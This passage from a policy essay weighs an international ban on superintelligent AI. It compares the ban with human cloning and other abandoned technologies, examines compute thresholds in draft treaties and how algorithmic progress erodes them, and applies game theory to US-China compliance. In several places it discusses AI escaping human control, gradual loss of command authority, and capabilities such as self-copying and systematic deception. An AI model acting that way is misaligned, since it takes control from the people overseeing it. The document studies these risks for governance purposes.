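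Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the same complaint about Congress's first attempts at a ban. It says that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would forbid. Tegmark's comparison with vaccines doesn't help here, because making better vaccines brings a company no closer to cloning a child, while making a better programming tool may well bring it closer to AGI.

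The number of capable actors and the visibility of their work matter less to the comparison. Only a few teams could attempt either technology today. AGI development is in some ways easier to monitor, because it needs thousands of specialised chips, while cloning needs a laboratory and willing surrogates. This advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

A failed cloning attempt immediately injures particular women and babies, which discourages others from trying. AI benefits its users first, and the catastrophe that Tegmark fears might give no useful warning. An AGI ban would also have to be far more reliable than a cloning ban. The rule against editing embryos survived He Jiankui's violation, and a cloning ban violated once every twenty years would be a great success, but an AGI ban with the same record might be a complete failure.

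Barnett thinks a taboo around software would be hard to build, since few people find chatbots repulsive. That could change if AI takes their jobs. There is already plenty of opposition. Tegmark cites a poll in which 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain.

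However, stigma restrained cloning mainly because it threatened the careers of the few people with the necessary skills. AI researchers face the opposite incentive. Drago mentions one who turned down a $1 billion offer from Meta. Public fear might produce a law, but it is unlikely to make building AGI shameful among the people who can do it while the profession rewards them so well.

### Other technologies that people held back

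Cloning is only one case, and supporters of a ban can point to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

One of them is geoengineering, in particular spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Nobody has deployed it, partly because climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Opponents then cite the lack of evidence that it is safe, but that evidence is hard to gather without experiments.

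Nuclear power spread, but many countries then restricted it. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut costs by a steady fraction. Safety rules in the United States then made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies built fewer plants and so learned less, which kept the technology expensive and made it easier to reject.

In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But no one ran a covid challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

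AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. The public blames regulators when something they approved goes wrong but rarely thanks them for successes, which gives them a reason to be cautious. An AI regulator might well be cautious for the same reason.

There are good reasons to discount these cases, and AI Impacts gives several itself. The biggest is that it is unclear who would have made money from these technologies. Geoengineering would help the whole world, but nobody could charge everyone who benefited, and a drug company would have earned little extra by selling its vaccine a month sooner. AI companies can charge for what they make. The geoengineering taboo also worked on a small field at an early stage, and AI research is long past that stage. The taboo was fragile too. After the editor of a major climate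 journal broke it, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Partial success is also worth less with AI. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the danger, but a single AI system might endanger everyone. It is easy to recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but hard to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine. The comparison is further weakened because none of the three technologies seemed likely to give one great power a decisive advantage over another.

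*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes examples that come closer to that. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In an AI case from the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

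The motives behind these decisions varied widely. In a few cases governments seem to have worried about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion. In others, cost or a quarrel between departments explained the decision. For centuries nobody built mechanised sawmills in England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

So restraint is more common than the phrase "you can't stop progress" suggests, but many of its causes would not help someone designing a ban. Governments found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing during development, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. Maas thinks these features are weak or absent in AI.

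### Technologies nobody built are hard to count

Nobody can calculate from the existing lists how often countries give up a technology they expect to be valuable, because rejected technologies are less likely to be recorded. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but a weapon that a committee rejected in 1955 may be mentioned only in an archive, if anywhere. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate restraint, and that they also explain it away by assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

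It is also possible to overstate how much restraint there has been. Nobody knows how valuable an unbuilt technology would have been, and enthusiasts tend to exaggerate. Teller's bomb is an impressive example of restraint only if it would have been more useful than several smaller bombs, which is doubtful. Some apparent restraint is also fake. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons but secretly continued its programme, so for years an observer might have counted this as a case of successful restraint.

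AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Its researchers brainstorm, ask around and search the literature, then choose promising examples. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because they set out to find cases of restraint rather than cases of temptation in general.

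A fairer test would start with the technologies that military planners at a given date expected to be decisive, then find out what happened to each one. This would include forgotten projects and prevent anyone from deciding in hindsight which technologies had mattered. Until someone does this, the long lists show that restraint is possible, but they can't be used to estimate its probability for AGI.

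### Whether rulers have their own reason to refuse

Most of these cases involve people giving something up for the sake of others. Tegmark thinks AGI would be different, because it would threaten the rulers who built it. In Lisbon he said that no government, including China's, has an incentive to build AGI and then lose power to it, and called the competition "a suicide race". Aguirre agrees that if humanity loses control, the American government and the Chinese Communist Party lose control of their countries too. If they are right, a ban would need much less altruism than the cloning comparison implies, and also less enforcement.

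In his debate with Ball, recorded by The Cognitive Revolution, Tegmark distinguished the race for economic and military dominance, which countries can win with AI tools they control, from a possible race to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He was confident that China's leaders would never allow such a release. He cited Elon Musk's account of telling senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would run the country instead of the Party. Tegmark said that the officials looked dismayed and that China issued its first AI regulations within about a month.

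The story is second-hand, and the regulations are poor evidence for it. China already had rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes in January 2023. Its summer 2023 rules covered chatbots and similar services for the public, not superintelligence. The Party would plausibly hate to lose control, but it is harder to say whether its leaders, or anyone else's, would recognise the danger in time.

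Grace uses a simple game with invented numbers to show how much depends on the answer. Two players have ten units each, and building AI uses up one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other has. But if either player builds, there is some chance that the AI destroys everything and both players lose their ten units.

If that chance is 50%, each player should do whatever it expects the other to do. If it expects its rival to hold back, it loses one unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. If it expects the rival to build, it loses six units on average by building and ten by holding back.

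Changing the chance of destruction changes the game. With Grace's payoffs, a player whose rival holds back should still build if the chance is below 45%. If destruction is ten times as bad as losing to the rival, which seems more realistic, that figure falls to about 8%. But a player whose rival is building should build too unless the chance is above 90%, and this figure stays the same however bad destruction is. The player can't prevent the disaster by holding back, so it might as well avoid being defeated if there is no disaster. (This assumes that a second project adds no further risk. If it did, holding back would look better.)

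Tegmark puts the chance of doom at 90% or more if AI remains unregulated. Ball put it at a small fraction of 1%, though he later said he made the number up on the spot. In surveys that Grace cited in 2022, the typical machine learning researcher gave 5–10% for human extinction. A government would hardly need a treaty if it agreed with Tegmark, and would want to race if it agreed with Ball. If its estimate fell somewhere in between, it would want to know what its rival was doing. Cloning never raised that problem, because no government has had to worry that a rival was ahead in human cloning.

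Rulers might also lose control without deciding to take the risk. Aguirre describes a military commander who faces an enemy with AI-assisted command and starts to rely on a very capable AI of his own. It keeps giving good advice, until the commander's job is just to click "yes, go ahead". Aguirre means this as a reason not to build AGI, but it also weakens Tegmark's prediction. Each step makes the commander stronger against his human enemies, and he may never reach a point where wanting to keep control makes him stop.

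Ball, who opposes a ban, suspects that no leading American company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. He and Tegmark both assume that the danger will be obvious beforehand to whoever has the power to stop. Aguirre is less sure, and expects that enough people would see AGI as taking power away from its owners only after an intense campaign of persuasion or a serious AI disaster.

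### What the precedent proves

The history of human cloning refutes the claim that people inevitably build whatever they can. Confident and well-informed people said that someone would soon clone a human, and 25 years later nobody seems to have done it, even without a treaty. Anyone who says that AGI is inevitable therefore needs an argument specific to AGI rather than a general law of technology.

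Barnett and his colleagues do have such an argument, and the cloning case doesn't rebut it. No great power has given up cloning while believing that cloning would decide a contest with a rival, so the precedent doesn't show whether two rivals would both give up a technology that each thought decisive. The history of weapons is better evidence on that question, because governments wanted weapons.

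## Defining what is forbidden

People need to know before they start a project whether a ban forbids it. A ban can forbid an outcome, such as creating superintelligence; an input, which in practice means training runs above a certain number of operations; or an activity, such as research into more efficient training. The most detailed proposals combine all three because each has gaps alone.

### Forbidding the outcome

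"No superintelligence" is a good slogan but would make a bad law. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez (2025) criticises proposals that define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. A court could not be sure that a system met this definition until the system had killed everyone. She wants the law to forbid the steps that make a catastrophe possible, and to punish whoever takes them regardless of intent. European law similarly holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took every possible care.

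The blog post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) raised the problem of definition earlier and asked whether vagueness matters much when the law uses vague terms all the time. Hernandez answers that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a similar mistake about AGI. She also expects companies to treat a vague ban as multinationals treat tax law, hiring lawyers to find what they can do while staying just within the law. Her rough guess is that multinationals get away with about 80% of what tax law was meant to stop.

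Nobody, including the developer, can apply an outcome definition in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they say no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Hernandez's own suggestion is to set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as a model being able to copy itself, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. These are much clearer than "could cause extinction", but they have the same weakness, because testers can measure them only after someone has trained the model. By then the weights exist, and someone could steal them or run them in secret.

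Hernandez takes the nuclear rules as her model, with figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Inspectors use the first two figures to judge when missing material might be enough for a bomb, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export-control arrangement, so these are not quite bans. But anyone with the right equipment can check them without setting off a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably training compute. Hernandez distrusts compute limits because she expects companies to find ways around them, but her nuclear examples are a fairly good argument for using them.

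A precise rule can also fail to serve its purpose. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 listed particular models and features, and outlawed new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Gun dealers could tell what was illegal, but powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles remained on sale.

### Whether a law has to define superintelligence

In his debate with Tegmark on The Cognitive Revolution, Dean Ball said he fears a ban would outlaw useful systems, because a statute would have to define superintelligence. He expects legislators to ban "GPT N plus 2". If GPT-5 is the current model, they would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because it sounded too frightening. Researchers would then struggle to find out whether GPT-7 was safe, since they would have to build at least large parts of it to test it. If governments licensed one group to do so, that group would have a monopoly on the technology,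 which Ball also considers dangerous.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence at all. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused babies to be born without arms or legs. A rule against drugs that do exactly that would be a poor response, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead make the company measure a new drug's effects, and independent experts decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms. (Tegmark said that thalidomide harmed over 100,000 American babies. The worldwide figure was nearer 10,000, and few of them were American because the FDA had not approved the drug, which helps his argument.)

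An AI company would similarly have to show that its system would not escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, and the standard would rise with the system's power. Tegmark thinks nobody could currently meet it for superintelligence, so the rule would work as a ban.

Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for statements they can check, such as that a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than for proof that its aircraft will never crash. No list of such statements exists for a system that can do almost anything. He also worries that industries threatened by AI would capture the regulator, which might end up requiring companies to show that a model won't cause job losses.

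Tegmark's proposal avoids the word "superintelligence", but examiners would have to decide what counts as safe. Unlike a drug that fails its trial, a dangerous model might leak or cause harm before release. To prevent this, the rule would have to require approval before training. Tegmark points out that nuclear engineers must show that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely before they start building a reactor. But they can estimate the risk from the design, and nobody can yet do that for a neural network. An honest examiner might therefore have to refuse every large training run, and a limit on size would achieve the same result with much less administration.

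### What the MIRI agreement forbids

The agreement that MIRI's researchers drafted in November 2025 includes such limits. A conference version by Scher and colleagues followed in July 2026. The draft defines superintelligence by outcome, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to establish that someone exceeded them and would not have to apply the definition.

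| Limit in the MIRI agreement | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No run of further training on an existing model may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Runs above it need approval and may use only approved methods |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

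The Strict Threshold is below the amount of compute developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous, and better algorithms will make future runs of the same size more powerful.

The rule on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many had open weights that anyone could download, so no government can recall them. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits how much they can improve them. The limit applies to each run, which leaves unclear whether ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model count as one. Inspectors could refuse to approve the second run, but a final text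 should settle the question.

The H100 is an NVIDIA chip, and an H100-equivalent is any hardware with the same computing capacity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Running at half their maximum speed on low-precision arithmetic, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore reach the Monitored Threshold in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold. To stop people from splitting up a larger cluster, the draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, work together or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second.

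The main advantage of defining a ban by inputs is that a developer can apply these rules before starting, by multiplying the speed of the chips by the length of the run. Inspectors can do the same if they know about the chips, which is a separate problem.

For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more lenient. It let an international agency decide and treated 30 days of silence as approval, unless the agency asked for more time. The newer version is safer because a slow regulator can't approve a run by default, but it lets either the United States or China block a medium-sized project in Paris or Bangalore, so France and India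 might well refuse to sign.

### What would stay legal

People could keep running existing models in monitored data centres. They could train models using less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone, and work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

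Allowing people to run existing models assumes that those models are not too capable. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That is much harder to say at the end of 2026, when AI already does some of the research at leading companies. A data centre could use a legally trained model to do research the draft prohibits without training anything, and the draft's compute thresholds would not reveal it. Scher and colleagues warned that the longer governments wait, the more they will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

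### Two other compute limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a worldwide ban above 10²⁴ FLOP before the MIRI draft, with regulation starting at 10²¹. The treaty would also ban AGI and superintelligence by name, whatever their training compute, and would forbid possessing or using systems above the cap as well as training them. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at more than ten times the cap, so the treaty would have outlawed a product that millions of people were using.

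Aguirre's limits in *Keep the Future Human* are much looser, at 10²⁷ FLOP for training, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would regulate systems less strictly if they lack one of these. Leading companies had already passed the scale at which MIRI would stop new training, but Aguirre's limit would have let them go well beyond the models of early 2025. Industry would accept a threshold of 10²⁷ more readily and it would be easier to monitor, but it would be much more likely to let a dangerous model through.

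### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, defines a new technique's compute efficiency gain as the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given capability. If the gain is *r* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today will take 10²⁴ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. With *r* = 3, that is 10²⁴ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, after three years.

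Scher and colleagues took their figure of 3 from a study of language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes similar numbers from other sources. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3. The last figure is weaker support for the others because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

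More recent data suggest a much higher rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, to estimate how quickly the requirement fell. The median gain across levels is 16× a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement is about 60×. MIRI combined this with older work to predict a gain of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2× and 200×.

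That is a very wide range, but 20 is probably the best single figure for this purpose. The older study covered only pre-training, the text-prediction stage. Much recent progress has come from later stages, which the MIRI estimate includes. The work that Epoch AI had listed by September 2026 doesn't appear to include a newer yearly rate.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the run needs less than 10²² FLOP |
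|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of MIRI's range) | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 months | 6.6 |
| 3 (older estimate) | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days | 4.2 |
| 20 (MIRI's prediction) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 hours | 1.5 |
| 60 (MIRI's higher estimate for 2023–25) | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5 minutes | 1.1 |

After about eighteen months at a gain of 20, developers could do a currently forbidden run without telling anyone. By then, a run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce roughly what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

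There are good reasons to doubt the later rows, which are extrapolations. MIRI's prediction was for a single year, and nobody knows whether progress can stay that fast for three. The estimate also leaves out many proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, and unusual models affect the average. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author accepted both points but expected the missing models to make the estimate too low. He or she also noted that the rate was still high at levels that excluded the most unusual models.

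A more important caveat is that "catch-up" progress measures how few resources a follower needs to reach a level someone else has already reached. Followers can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, but neither gets them beyond the existing frontier. MIRI's figure is therefore a better guide to when a small secret project could reproduce a 2026 model than to when it could build the first AGI. The closeness of 2026 models to AGI makes this less reassuring.

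Small runs may also benefit less from new methods than large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses whether the most important improvements depend on scale. If a technique saves a lot of compute only in enormous runs, it will help a company with a huge data centre more than someone working below the threshold, and the threshold will remain effective for longer than the table suggests.

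Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the older rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought about as large an improvement on some benchmarks. OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. One discovery could therefore make a threshold obsolete before the committee that sets it next meets.

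Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. With a threefold gain each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three. With a twentyfold gain, it would have to fall below one in the first year. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

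Both treaties allow for revision. Miotti proposed a review conference at least once a year. In the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues see this need for consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the rules. It stops one country from raising the limit alone, but it also lets one country block a lasting reduction, and a fixed limit gets weaker every year as training becomes more efficient. This has arguably happened already, since MIRI's 2025 limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same one Miotti chose in 2023. If efficiency triples each year, a run of that size could achieve in 2025 what would have taken nine times as much compute in 2023.

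### Forbidding research

The only way to preserve a threshold without constantly lowering it is to slow the progress that erodes it. The MIRI agreement therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute needed
- ways to train a model across many scattered computers, or to get around the thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
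- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A research division would decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work.

American nuclear law provides a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without government help. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

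Some of this research is easy to recognize as illegal in advance. AI chip designers and their employers know what they are working on. Training methods are harder to classify because the rule depends on how much a method would help, which researchers often learn only by trying it. A student who wants to make a medical model cheaper to train might find a method that works for every model. The student could ask the research division beforehand, but the division would be guessing too. So this part of the activity definition has the same defect as a ban on outcomes.

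For runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft reverses the rule and allows only techniques on an approved list. An inspector can check a method against the list without knowing how well the method will work. But the list also blocks harmless ideas until officials approve them, and officials have little to gain from approving them.

Most cloning laws name a specific technique, nuclear transfer, so they may miss later methods. Scientists have already made eggs from the skin cells of mice. If they learn to make both eggs and sperm from human cells, one person could in principle supply both. The child would have a single genetic parent but would not be an exact copy of that person, and the process would not involve nuclear transfer. Canada's law is broader and does not depend on the method, so it might cover this case.

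An AI ban could become outdated in the same way. Scher and colleagues point out that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by another method, such as imitating the brain more closely. They therefore define AI very broadly, but admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't cover spellcheckers.

### Which useful work would divide governments

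Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but the UN talks failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Negotiators on AI could probably get many signatures for a declaration against superintelligence, but they would have trouble agreeing on what to do about useful AI work closely related to it.

The draft already permits most medical AI, and governments could agree on further exceptions. But general models are often very good at specialised work. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both Epoch's general capability index and its mathematics index. If the best research assistant is a general model, permission to build narrow ones will not satisfy scientists. And if negotiators allow a large general model because hospitals will use it, they will have exempted the kind of system they meant to ban.

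Governments would argue more over AI that writes software, because almost every large business can use it and it is also the tool most likely to automate AI research. A government with a large software industry would want a generous exception to the ban, while one that feared superintelligence would oppose any exception.

Chips are probably the closest match to research cloning. China makes some AI chips but depends on older manufacturing technology, and it is trying hard to catch up. A ban on better chip manufacturing would leave it behind for as long as the agreement lasted. In 2005, Chinese diplomats said that China opposed reproductive cloning but could not accept wording that also covered useful research. They could make the same argument about chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also object, because the chip industry is so important to them and some of the processes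 used to make AI chips also produce chips for phones.

France and Germany tried to avoid the argument about cloning by leaving research out of their proposed treaty. Negotiators on AI could not leave the disputed work for a later treaty in this way, because AI has no step to ban that is as clear as putting an embryo into a womb. They would have to limit training, chips or research from the start.

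## What rival powers gain by complying or cheating

A government that knows exactly what a ban forbids may still break it in secret if it expects to gain or thinks its rival is already cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what the United States and China would each have to believe for a ban to hold, though it can't predict what either will do.

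### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Most people who call a ban hopeless have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, even if they don't name it. Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the game in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the game, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

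An arms race can work the same way. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, gives an example in which building nuclear weapons costs 1, and a country that has them when its rival doesn't can take 2 from the rival. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

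If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 2 by holding back. So A builds in either case. B faces the same payoffs and builds too, so each ends up with −1 when both could have had 0 by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each country still gains by breaking the promise.

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather share a stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence. Their payoffs are:

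| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by building. If B builds, A should build too, since 1 is better than 0. There are two stable outcomes, both holding back or both building, and a treaty would have to get the countries to the first, which is better. Nobody needs to force either country to comply, as long as each is confident enough that the other will.

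How confident each power must be that the other will comply depends on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that B will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But their table makes being cheated only slightly worse than racing (0 instead of 1), and someone who fears conquest would choose a much lower number. If the lone complier gets −20, A has to be about 72% sure that B will hold back. Two people can therefore agree that the powers are in a stag hunt and still disagree about whether a treaty would be safe to sign.

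### What decides which game it is

The dispute over a ban is largely about which of these games the powers are playing. As in Grace's game, that depends mainly on how the danger of AGI compares with the prize. In the blog post's model, a country that builds alone either wins or, with probability *r*, causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is below 50% and a stag hunt when it is above. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

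The post is partly a reply to a tweet by Hunter Ash, who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. That depends on whether each side would rather build alone or have both hold back, and a side doesn't lose to its rival in either case. Fear of losing can still wreck the agreement, because each side must then be more confident that the other will hold back.

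One reader objected that decision-makers may value winning far more than their countries do. Superintelligence might, for example, keep an ageing ruler from dying. The post's author replied that few people in government think about life extension when making these decisions. That is probably true for now, but a ruler who took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would presumably also notice that it might extend his life.

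Abraham and colleagues get either game from a single formula. In their model somebody is certain to build AGI, and each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country hurries, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival hurries has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

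(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%, which makes the left side 2.4. If *c*, the harm from the shared danger, is smaller than that, both countries hurry. If it is larger, mutual caution also becomes stable. Diplomats could raise the right side by persuading both governments that *c* is large, or lower the left side by promising the loser a share of the benefits, which narrows the gap between *A* and *B*. Whatever the numbers, a country that expects its rival to hurry should hurry too.

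In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 0.6, so the net temptation to hurry is 1.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cooperation is stable as long as it earns a country at least 0.2 more per round than hurrying would. If the chance is 50%, cooperation has to earn at least 1.8 more. On this model, countries find it harder to cooperate as AGI gets closer, so 2020 would have been a better time to start than the end of 2026. Cooperation is also stable only if it earns more than hurrying before AGI arrives, which is doubtful when better AI systems bring in more money.

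Other models differ mostly in whether they include the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses by this measure, so every country races. The paper uses this measure because it considers defeat by a rival an immediate danger and losing control of AI a future one. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so it can only show what happens if governments ignore that possibility. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, adds the accumulating danger to a race model and finds that this danger could create conditions for cooperation.

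### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

According to Katzke and Futerman, people who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they undermine the case for racing.

A government that wants above all to survive should prefer that nobody build superintelligence. If China saw that an American project was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have good reason to attack before the project was finished, and might hope to keep the war limited. If the project succeeded but nobody controlled the system, a system able to defeat a superpower could also defeat the country that built it. If a few people controlled it, they would have the same advantage over their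 own country as over foreign ones, and could stage a coup.

This reply works well for people who hold both assumptions, but less well for a government that expects AGI to bring large but gradual gains, because that government has less to fear from racing and still has a lot to gain. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that American policy in 2024 mostly sought a general technological lead rather than superintelligence. The warning about a coup should also worry a legislature more than a president, who might expect to be one of the few people in control.

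One of the paper's examples shows how fragile the better outcome is. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, which would end humanity. It thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. So it builds. If inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, it would stop by the same reasoning.

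*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also favours cooperation, and argues that limited, agreed checks would probably not raise the risk of war and might lower it. It considers cooperation far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. It is uncertain whether they will, and much of the disagreement about a ban is over this question.

### How a race affects safety

One benefit of complying is that a country avoids a race to build AGI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is skill minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

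Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when skill and safety vary over equally wide ranges:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
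| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them make the race more dangerous, and, more surprisingly, so does information about rivals' progress. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing about their rivals have less reason to. All these risks fall when skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

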